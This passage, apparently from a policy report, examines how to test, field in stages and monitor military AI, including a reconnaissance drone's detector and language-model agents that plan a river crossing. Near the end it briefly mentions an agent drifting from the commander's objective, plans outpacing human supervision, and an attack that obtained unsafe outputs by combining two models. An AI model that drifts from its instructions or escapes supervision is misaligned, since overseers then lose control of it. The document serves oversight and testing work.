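But with only five or six earlier versions, the estimate of K is very uncertain. A more serious problem is that the new version may differ too much from the earlier ones for their record to apply. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish these two sources of error in any argument from similar products, and say that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists. They also show that a good history proves little by itself. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a uniform prior still gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail next time. Even this figure assumes that each project is an independent trial with the same chance of success.

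### Growth curves

If engineers correct faults as testing goes on, the failure rate should fall over time. A *reliability growth curve* describes this improvement and extends it into the future. One widely used version is the Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army analysis organisation where he developed it:

**N(t) = λt^β**

N(t) is the expected total number of failures after t hours of testing, and λ sets the scale. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer if β is below 1, and become more frequent if β is above 1.

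Suppose the drone fails ten times in its first 100 hours and β is 0.6. Ten times as many hours multiply the number of failures by 10^0.6, or about 4, so the model predicts about 40 failures by 1,000 hours. The current mean time between failures is

**t / (β × N(t))**

which rises from about 17 hours after 100 hours of testing to about 42 hours after 1,000. Dividing 1,000 hours by 40 failures would give only 25 hours, because it includes failures from before the improvements. Progress becomes slower, however. The drone would need about 8,800 hours of testing to reach 100 hours between failures.

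Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Their explanation is that engineers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

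In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense proposes similar curves for autonomous systems. Testers would plot major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time to estimate when the system will be good enough and see whether it is falling behind. The department does not prescribe a particular model, but it warns against choosing one that does not suit the data, estimating its parameters badly or ignoring its assumptions. It adds that simple models may not suit complex systems.

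Poor estimates are a serious problem early in a programme. With only ten failures, an estimate of 0.6 for β is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 1.0. The forecast for 1,000 hours could then range from 20 to 100 failures, and at the upper end the drone would not be improving.

The department's most important warning for military AI is that "most models do not account for environmental changes". Suppose the drone fails 12 times per 100 hours in snow and 2 times per 100 hours in clear weather, and its software never changes. In winter, testers fly 80% of their hours in snow and record 10 failures per 100 hours. In spring, they fly only 20% in snow and record 4. A growth curve fitted to these results would show rapid improvement, and its forecast for the next winter would be too optimistic. Testers can fit a separate curve for each condition, but each curve would be based on fewer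 failures.

Retraining causes another difficulty for growth models, which generally assume that engineers remove a fault and leave everything else as it was, or that occasional setbacks average out. A retrained detector may change its output for any image. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in ordinary software, a repair can introduce a new fault far worse than the old one. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. Testers can at least check a growth model by fitting it to the first half of the record and comparing its forecast with the second half.

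### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures must be so rare that no practical number of missions could show that a system is safe. Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a standard that Littlewood and Strigini consider reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

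They calculated what testing could contribute. If a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and testers know nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 91% chance of another 100 but only a 50% chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion, or about 114,000 years. A 1,000-hour test can support an even chance of a million failure-free hours only for someone who believed in that figure before the test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests with evidence about the design and the manufacturer's history helps, but not enough to establish reliability at such levels.

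*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for failure-free missions to driverless cars, counting each mile as a trial. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

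Showing that one system is safer than another takes much longer. If driverless cars had a fatality rate 20% below that of humans, developers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The human fatality rate would also change over that time, and it had already fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison of injury rates would need only 161 million miles.

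*Conservative Bayesian inference* can sometimes reduce these numbers. Ordinary Bayesian updating needs a complete prior distribution, which assessors can rarely defend. With the conservative method, they state only what they can support, for instance that design reviews and earlier tests make them 90% confident that the drone's failure rate is at most 0.1%. They then use the least favourable prior that fits this statement. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1%, this prior puts 90% of the probability at 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%, where an unacceptable drone is hardest to detect. The assessors then need 83 failure-free missions to become 95% confident that the drone meets the requirement, compared with 299 in the ordinary test. If they could defend only 50% confidence at the start, they would need 326.

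*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the same calculation to autonomous vehicles. If assessors start with 90% confidence that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, they need 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million. The advantage disappears if failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives, and all the methods require impractically long distances. The method also depends on the initial confidence, and for a neural network there may be little engineering evidence to support a figure such as 90%.

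The other option is to avoid relying on one piece of software for extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline under which assessors may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants must also have separate safety mechanisms. Testers could demonstrate that failure rate with about 30,000 failure-free demands. A runtime assurance monitor provides a similar safeguard for the drone's route planner, but no monitor can check the detector's classification of a harvester in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini also note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because protection against the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that help protect against faults.

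### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis now have a far larger record than any that existed in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with a human benchmark that it builds from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

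| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if the true average were nearly nine, which is plausible given a count of three, the reduction would still be about 85%. Large differences take far fewer miles to demonstrate than the 20% improvement Kalra and Paddock used as their example.

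Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's record with that of human drivers. At the 2013 human rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Waymo does not yet have enough miles for separate fatal-crash statistics, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Its cars added 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace they would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

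Waymo calculated these figures itself, but there is independent evidence. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the research institute of US car insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. This result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies do not have to disclose comparable mileage.

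Results differ widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. Both results can be right because the institute included crashes without injuries, covered an earlier period and used a different benchmark. One overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to a particular city or type of crash.

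The result also depends on how the human benchmark is calculated. Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be roughly 75%. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make its cars look over 70% worse than they are.

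Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with average drivers, who include distracted people in old cars. They argue that the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. The right comparison depends on the decision. A city considering driverless taxis may care about the drivers they would replace, while a buyer choosing between a driverless car and a new car with automatic emergency braking needs a comparison between those two cars.

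Waymo's record also has a gap like the drone's. The cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall, so neither Waymo's data nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow, and adding miles in Phoenix won't change that. Before each release, Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough using a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, rather than these crash statistics.

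### Why war is harder to measure

Armed forces may find it harder to test in varied conditions than to fly enough missions. A fleet of 100 drones making two flights a day would complete 299 missions in under two days, but those missions would cover only one spell of weather, one stretch of the front and one set of enemy habits. In the two months before the next update, the fleet would complete 12,000 missions, enough to put an upper bound of 0.025% on the failure rate if none failed and analysts could check them all.

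Phoenix will probably have much the same roads and traffic next year as it does now, but a front can move from farmland into a city within weeks, and the drone may arrive there with a new camera and a new crew. The upper limit from the wheat fields then applies to missions that nobody flies any more. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that testers could not use growth models to predict a program's reliability in one environment from results in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the two, and this is still a good reason for caution about military forecasts.

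An enemy also studies the drone's weaknesses in order to exploit them, whereas other road users don't study a driverless car to make it crash. Suppose a certain pattern of camouflage netting hides tanks from the detector, and one tank in 1,000 carries it by chance. In 2,000 encounters, testers would expect two misses from this cause. If the enemy discovers the weakness and fits the netting to half its tanks, the miss rate from this cause rises from 0.1% to 50%. More missions before the discovery would have made the 0.1% estimate more precise, but would not have warned testers of the jump.

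Testers can search for such weaknesses, but the results do not give a probability of failure, since nobody knows which weakness the enemy will find or when. Successful use can also change the record. If the drone finds every tank in the open, the enemy will stop leaving them there. Recall will then fall because the easy targets are gone, even if the detector is as good as before.

Armed forces also lack a benchmark for human performance like the one from police reports and mileage data. No public record shows how many vehicles human observers miss per flight, by terrain and weather. The comparison of Maven with the XVIII Airborne Corps' analysts is a rare public example of such a benchmark, and it comes from tests. Observers' reports from before the war would be a poor substitute even if somebody had kept them, because those observers may have searched different ground for different targets.

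A unit could create its own benchmark by switching off the detector on randomly chosen training flights over a range with hidden vehicles. If operators miss 30% of the vehicles without the detector and 20% with it, a trial with about 290 vehicles in each of the two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is manageable, and it is enough because missed vehicles are common. Its result would support a claim about those operators, that version of the detector and the camouflage the testers thought to use.

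## Staged fielding, monitoring and retesting

A trial result can justify fielding the drone even if it holds only for certain operators, one version of the detector and familiar camouflage, as long as the permission has the same limits. Officials can widen the permission as evidence accumulates and narrow it when conditions change. They need to decide beforehand what evidence each stage requires, who supervises the drone and which results would send it back for retesting.

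### Graded autonomy

Porter and colleagues designed their staged release for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate credibly. Their example is a robot neurosurgeon that would diagnose patients, plan operations and carry them out. Blood vessels run differently in every brain, and a simulator that was wrong by a millimetre might hide a fatal mistake. Hospitals have the same problem with residents, doctors who are training in a specialty. Residents start with low-risk work while an experienced doctor stands by and asks what they would do in harder cases. Those who give good answers get riskier tasks and less supervision.

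Under *graded autonomy with limited capability fielding*, testers examine a system's least risky useful capability, and the armed forces approve only that one. While using this capability in exercises and operations, the system records what it would have done with its riskier ones. Porter and colleagues call these "shadow" decisions, and a trial made up of them is a *silent trial*. An autonomous fighter might start with reconnaissance and record when it would have made an electronic attack on enemy equipment. If evaluators find those decisions sound, the fighter may carry out such attacks, but a human must approve each one.

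Unlike a feature added in a later release, the riskier capability already exists in nearly final form and only lacks approval. Developers can freeze the software during the silent trial, so the record describes the product they want approved. If they change one part of the decision software, testers may have to repeat regression tests on approved capabilities that depend on it.

The reconnaissance drone might go through four stages, with invented thresholds:

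| What the drone may do | Evidence needed first | Supervision | Rule for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film along a fixed route and draw boxes | Operational test with ordinary operators | Operator checks every box before reporting it | Precision below 80% in an audit: detector off until testers find the cause |
| 2. Turn towards a box for a closer look | 300 missions on which its recorded turns stayed within limits, and 50 flights on a surrogate | Operator can cancel any turn, and runtime assurance guards the boundary | One boundary crossing, or operators cancel more than 5% of turns in a month |
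| 3. Send its surest sightings straight to headquarters | Fewer than 2% false among the sightings it would have sent during stage 2 | Operator reviews each report within five minutes and can withdraw it | More than five false reports in an audit of 100 |
| 4. Mark a vehicle with a laser for a strike | Range trials with tanks, tractors and buses, and a review of every mark it would have made during stage 3 | Commander approves each mark and each strike | One mark on a civilian vehicle, or any new version of the detector |

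The rule for stage 3 allows for chance. If 2% of reports are false, an audit of 100 will include more than five false ones only about 1.5% of the time. The drone can be at different stages in different conditions, for example stage 3 over farmland in clear air and stage 1 in snow.

Commanders should agree to the rules for moving the drone back a stage before each stage begins, because a unit that has come to depend on the drone will resist losing a capability. Moving back also takes people. If the unit reassigns half its operators when the drone reaches stage 3, nobody will be free to check every box when it has to return to stage 2.

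### What a silent trial misses

Silent trials suit the detector well. The drone films the same barn whether or not anyone sees the detector's box, and analysts can later compare the recorded box with ground truth. Silent trials suit the route planner less well because, as with replayed recordings, its choices cannot change what the camera films next. If the planner would have turned left at the barn but the drone keeps to its fixed route, the planner makes its next choice from a place it would not have reached. If the planner's choices match the fixed route at 90% of decision points and a mission has 20 such points, the drone will follow the planner's choices throughout in only about 12% of missions.

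The system never acts on the recorded choice, so testers cannot see what would have followed. The left turn might have used the battery power that the drone needed to get home, or the drone's engine noise might have sent the tank's crew into the woods. A false report might have drawn a patrol away from its post if the system had sent it. The trial also does not show how well operators supervise the new capability, since they have not yet had to.

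Testers can fill some of the gaps by continuing the recorded situations in a simulator, or by letting the drone carry out a random sample of its choices over a training range. They can also show the operator each turn the planner proposes and let the operator decide whether to accept it. This shows the real consequences only of turns that looked sensible to the operator, so the worst proposals remain untested. The first missions of each new stage are therefore still a test and need closer supervision than later ones.

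### Certifying one task at a time

Permission for each stage of fielding has to state what the system may do. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends *task-based certification*, in which testers judge whether a system can perform a task its mission requires, instead of passing or failing it on each requirement. The drone might meet its requirements for recall, turning radius and reporting time and still be unable to follow a column of tanks for 20 minutes.

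Testers break the task into subtasks, build realistic scenarios and measure results such as accuracy, time and safety. For the vehicle column, the drone's subtasks might be finding it, keeping it in view, counting the vehicles and reporting their direction. If the drone succeeds at each subtask 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes the whole task only 81% of the time. Testing the subtasks shows where the drone is weak, but testers still have to run the whole task before certifying the drone.

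A certificate might cover using a drone to report armoured vehicles over farmland, in dry weather, from 300 to 600 metres, with version 7 of the detector and one trained operator per drone. A commander who sends the drone into snow then knows that no certificate covers that use. The department advises withholding certification for any task on which a system has not proved trustworthy, while allowing the system to do other tasks.

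The department acknowledges that evaluating complex decisions involves some subjectivity and that realistic scenarios take time to develop. Its guidebook is advisory and does not cover organisational responsibilities, so a programme must look elsewhere for rules on who may sign or withdraw a certificate.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with tests, analysis or design documents. They also record *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false.

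Suppose a programme wants to move the drone to stage 3. The main claim is that the drone can safely send its surest sightings over farmland to headquarters before the operator reviews them. In August, the supporting claims and evidence are:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of these sightings are false | 6 false ones in a random sample of 600 |
| Operators withdraw false reports before anyone acts on them | Operators withdrew 46 of 50 planted errors within five minutes |
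| The unit learns quickly when conditions change | Monitoring software raised an alarm within two days in each of three trials |

The first claim only just holds, because 6 errors in 600 give a 95% upper limit of slightly under 2%. When the harvest begins in September, analysts check another 40 sightings, all over stubble, and find that 6 are harvesters. If the true rate were 2%, they would find 6 or more in only about one in 7,000 such samples. The claim therefore fails over stubble, although the overall share of false sightings is still 1.9% (12 of 640). The programme can narrow the claim to fields before harvest and return the drone to stage 2 for flights over stubble, or it can retrain the detector and collect new evidence.

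The case records which evidence supports which claim, so reviewers can see what else the harvesters affect. For instance, if the 50 planted errors included no harvesters and operators find harvesters harder to reject, the five-minute review may no longer be enough.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) sets out a claims-based assurance process for US defence programmes. The process is meant to give programmes grounds for confidence that a system will meet its mission goals without unacceptable risk throughout its life, and to reconcile rigorous evaluation with faster deployment. The Department of Defense also points programmes to an existing process, AMLAS, for machine-learning components, and warns that assurance cases take considerable time to maintain and that overall confidence in a case is hard to assess.

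A well-organised case can still be wrong if its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone who does not depend on the drone being approved should therefore look for defeaters, which are reasons its case might be wrong.

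### Monitoring and retest triggers

The US Department of Defense manual of December 2024 requires programmes to monitor AI-enabled systems. The test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or surroundings that may require more testing, and must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate during service as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The programme manager must write the criteria that trigger new tests and reports after fielding.

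The manual sets no thresholds, so each programme has to choose its own. For the drone, the triggers might include:

| Change | Possible retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the detector | Standard test set, replay of recorded missions and a short trial with experienced operators |
| New camera | Flights over known targets with the old and new cameras |
| Move from farmland to a city | New operational test, starting again at stage 1 |
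| Enemy starts using a new type of netting | Range trial against that netting within days |
| One operator takes on four drones | Team test with all four in the air |

Test organisations must also support monitoring and governance of fielded systems. The manual's examples are automatic alerts, means of disengaging a system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. Going back to an earlier version is not always safer, however. Consider two versions of the detector with these recall rates:

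| | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stubble | 82% | 70% |
| Snow | 55% | 80% |
| October (90% stubble, 10% snow) | 79% | 71% |
| January (20% stubble, 80% snow) | 60% | 78% |

Returning to version 7 helps if the unit finds the fault over stubble in October, but makes the drone miss many more vehicles if the unit finds it in January. Testers should therefore keep running the old version on new recordings and check that it still works with the current ground station.

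Programmes can reduce retesting by separating critical software from the rest, which the Department of Defense calls *code isolation*. A new battery warning would then need only a short test, while a change to the flight controls would need a thorough one. This works only if the less critical software cannot corrupt the critical software or slow it down, as a battery warning would if it took processor time from the detector.

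Developers now also use AI to write software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If investigators find that a model introduced a fault, they can use these records to identify other software that needs retesting. AI-generated tests also need review, because a tool could make the same error about a requirement in both the code and the test.

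Monitoring may not happen even when rules require it. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed ten officials who worked on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the three may have been unsure partly because nobody had written a monitoring plan yet.

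### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as well as some less autonomous ones. It replaced a 2012 version and was still current when the Congressional Research Service described it in March 2026. If developers change a weapon after its initial operational test, they must run regression tests to check that critical safety features still work and to identify any new *operating states*, such as "searching", "tracking" or "attacking". New or revised states need tests of their own, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

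These rules suit software with clearly defined states better than a retrained neural network. A new detector may leave the "searching" and "attacking" states unchanged but classify a bus as an armoured vehicle, causing the weapon to enter the attacking state at the wrong time. Regression tests therefore also have to compare what the old and new versions detect in the same scenes.

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, and *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner that week, still treated the update as pending. Public reporting does not establish whether the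 update will keep the 2023 retesting rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, concerned that a rapid update could put American troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if it compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the public has little evidence for assessing how well the existing process works.

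Britain's main rule is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to defence AI generally, not only weapons, so it would cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone from the first stage. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their AI.

NATO relies on shared principles and leaves much of the certification to its members. Under the principles it adopted in 2021, AI applications should have well-defined uses and be tested and assured for those uses throughout their life. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO called for an alliance-wide landscape for testing AI.

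### The dispute over speed

Supporters of early fielding argue that people also die when fielding is delayed. A unit without the drone must send out patrols or rely on tired observers, who miss more vehicles. Real use also exposes the system to conditions that nobody thought to test. A finished weapon may arrive after the enemy has changed tactics.

Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an adversary learns to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. Suppose the enemy finds a new way to hide tanks every eight weeks, and each time the manufacturer needs three weeks to retrain a drone's detector and testers need another three to approve it. The drone is vulnerable for six weeks out of every eight. Automating the regression tests so that approval takes one week reduces this to four weeks. Skipping the tests would save another week but might let a worse fault through,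 so the example favours speeding up the tests over skipping them.

Critics reply that early fielding moves the risks of testing onto soldiers and civilians. Soldiers accept dangerous work, but they cannot judge a risk if nobody tells them what testers left out. Farmers below the drone have no say in whether it is fielded. An early-fielded drone might prevent six ambushes in the time that further tests would have taken, but also cause one strike on a harvester. Commanders may count this as a net benefit, even though the people on the harvester were harmed and received none of the protection.

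Staged fielding can answer much of this objection, because a unit can have the camera and detector now while testers continue to examine riskier functions. It works only if officials can refuse the next stage, which is hard when the next battle is close and the capability is already on board. Permissions that expire help by shifting the burden of proof from critics to the programme. For example, stage 3 could end automatically after three months unless the programme provides new evidence that the drone still works.

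A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems gives officials useful shortcuts but also pressures them to approve requests. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse relevant test data, and grant interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must document the reasons, but the published summary mentions no similar duty for approvals. If approving a request is easier than refusing it, officials will probably approve some doubtful systems.

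The memorandum also tells the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids wasted work on conventional equipment. But snowfall or a new enemy decoy may be a material change for a learned detector, even if its configuration is unchanged. The rule is safe for such a system only if somebody monitors its surroundings as well as its software.

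### Who judges the evidence

Programme managers have to deliver systems on time, so they may interpret doubtful results generously. Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to provide an independent judgement. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. His memorandum said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the change would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and said it would damage oversight.

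A year later, GAO warned that faster fielding could outpace the office. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, and without a comparable count from before the cuts, they don't show how much the cuts contributed to the low coverage. The gap matters for AI because the Department of Defense manual requires the office's approval for exceptions to the AI test procedures only for programmes on its oversight list.

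Oversight posts are also empty in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division. The department authorised ten in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026, according to KJZZ's report on the GAO survey. GAO expected the rest to stay empty.

New organisations for autonomous weapons may bring testers and users closer together. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations, called Project Agincourt, for a new autonomous warfare command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Testers inside such a command would know the users and their missions well, but a commander who wants the weapons soon would control their careers.

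Testers can help plan a programme's trials and share its recordings from the start without losing their independence, as long as someone outside the programme controls the reserved test data, writes the final evaluation and can publish a dissent. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback throughout. Adopting those practices could save time, because faults are easier to fix before the design is complete.

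Several recommendations in CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) would make testing faster without weakening it. The think tank wants the Pentagon to supply common, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. It also proposes adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because the risk to human life when they fail is different from that of crewed systems. Testers could then accept losing a cheap drone over an empty range if they learned something useful from the flight.

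CNAS also recommends identifying systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test, rather than relying on manufacturers or programme offices to report that they use AI. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose which components use AI, to avoid "hidden AI". Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked programmes in 2019 whether they involved AI, none responded, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did.

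## Testing language-model agents in command systems

The drone's detector has one narrow task, so testers can define a correct answer. Headquarters are starting to use AI for staff work, where a correct answer is much harder to define. A *language model* is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in response to a request. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it plan, call tools such as databases and calculators, and act over many steps.

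Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by dawn, and a planning officer asks an agent for three plans. The agent searches intelligence reports for usable bridges, looks up the weight of each vehicle, gets travel times from a route-planning program and hands the fuel calculations to a second agent. It reads each result before choosing its next step. After about 50 steps it presents three plans, and it drafts the orders once the officer has picked one.

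In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, launched a project of this kind called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says the agents will not select or strike targets autonomously, and it promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Agent Network is one of seven priority AI projects that were due to give first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

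### Why agents are harder to test

For the detector, testers could list the factors that matter and sample their combinations in a testbed. They cannot list everything a planning agent might do, because it can combine its tools in ways nobody foresaw. The agent also chooses its own inputs, so if testers cut one data link, it may consult different reports. If its plan is then worse, either the lost link or the change in reports could be the cause.

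Instruments can record every step the agent takes, but testers also need a standard to score the record against. Testers can check whether a tank is beside a barn. Scoring a choice of crossing is harder because two experienced officers may prefer different crossings, and both may work.

The evidence also goes out of date faster. Many agents rely on a model that runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change it without anyone at headquarters installing anything. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) orders officials to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. It also lists test and evaluation among the areas in which officials should remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. If two officers each spent an hour grading every one of 500 plans, the work would take 1,000 hours, enough to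 occupy six officers for the whole 30 days.

### How errors compound

Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error it leaves uncorrected spoils the plan. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a sound plan after 50 steps is

**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61**

or about 61%. After 100 steps it is 37%. To produce sound plans 95% of the time in 50 steps, the agent would need to get 99.9% of its steps right.

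An agent's steps are not independent, however, because each one uses the results of earlier ones. If the agent misreads a bridge's weight limit at step 6, it may choose the wrong road, calculate the wrong travel time and order too little fuel. When errors cluster like this, fewer plans contain an error. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of plans, the other 99% would be error-free. If no plan contained more than one error, half of the plans would contain one. A reliability of 99% per step can therefore mean anything from 50% to 99% for the whole task, and testers have to run whole tasks to find out.

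Agents can also correct their own errors. If the agent notices and repairs four in five, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of 50-step plans are sound, assuming errors are independent. Testers should therefore measure how often an agent recovers from an error as well as how often it makes one.

The same request can produce different plans on different runs, so testers need many runs to compare two versions. Suppose the current version succeeds 61% of the time and a new one 70%. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 15 percentage points, which would hide the improvement. Testers would need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

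### The August 2026 gap study

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public examination of this problem. The researchers, working through the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, asked how much confidence existing test methods can justify in agents that support commanders, and how officials should handle the remaining uncertainty.

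The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO military organisations, on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They extracted 240 test practices, counting any practice described in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage and against which criterion. They sorted the practices by eight dimensions: functional performance, non-functional performance, robustness, behavioural stability, differential performance, security, safety and human-machine teaming. They also sorted them by three life-cycle stages: component testing, integrated-system testing and monitoring after deployment. In July and August 2026 they held a dozen expert interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each.

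They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The right-hand column applies each one to the river crossing:

| Assumption behind existing tests | How the planning agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two plans each move one company, but one of the moves leaves the bridge unguarded |
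| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which reports to read |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally connects its own agent after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | An early choice of road changes every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent remembers last week's planning and uses it this week |
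| The objective stays fixed | The agent starts to put speed ahead of secrecy, and nobody can tell whether it adapted sensibly or misread the commander |
| Components behave as tested once combined | The fuel plan assumes one road and the reconnaissance plan another |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent revises its plans faster than the officer can check them |

The assumption about combined components also fails in security tests. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone.

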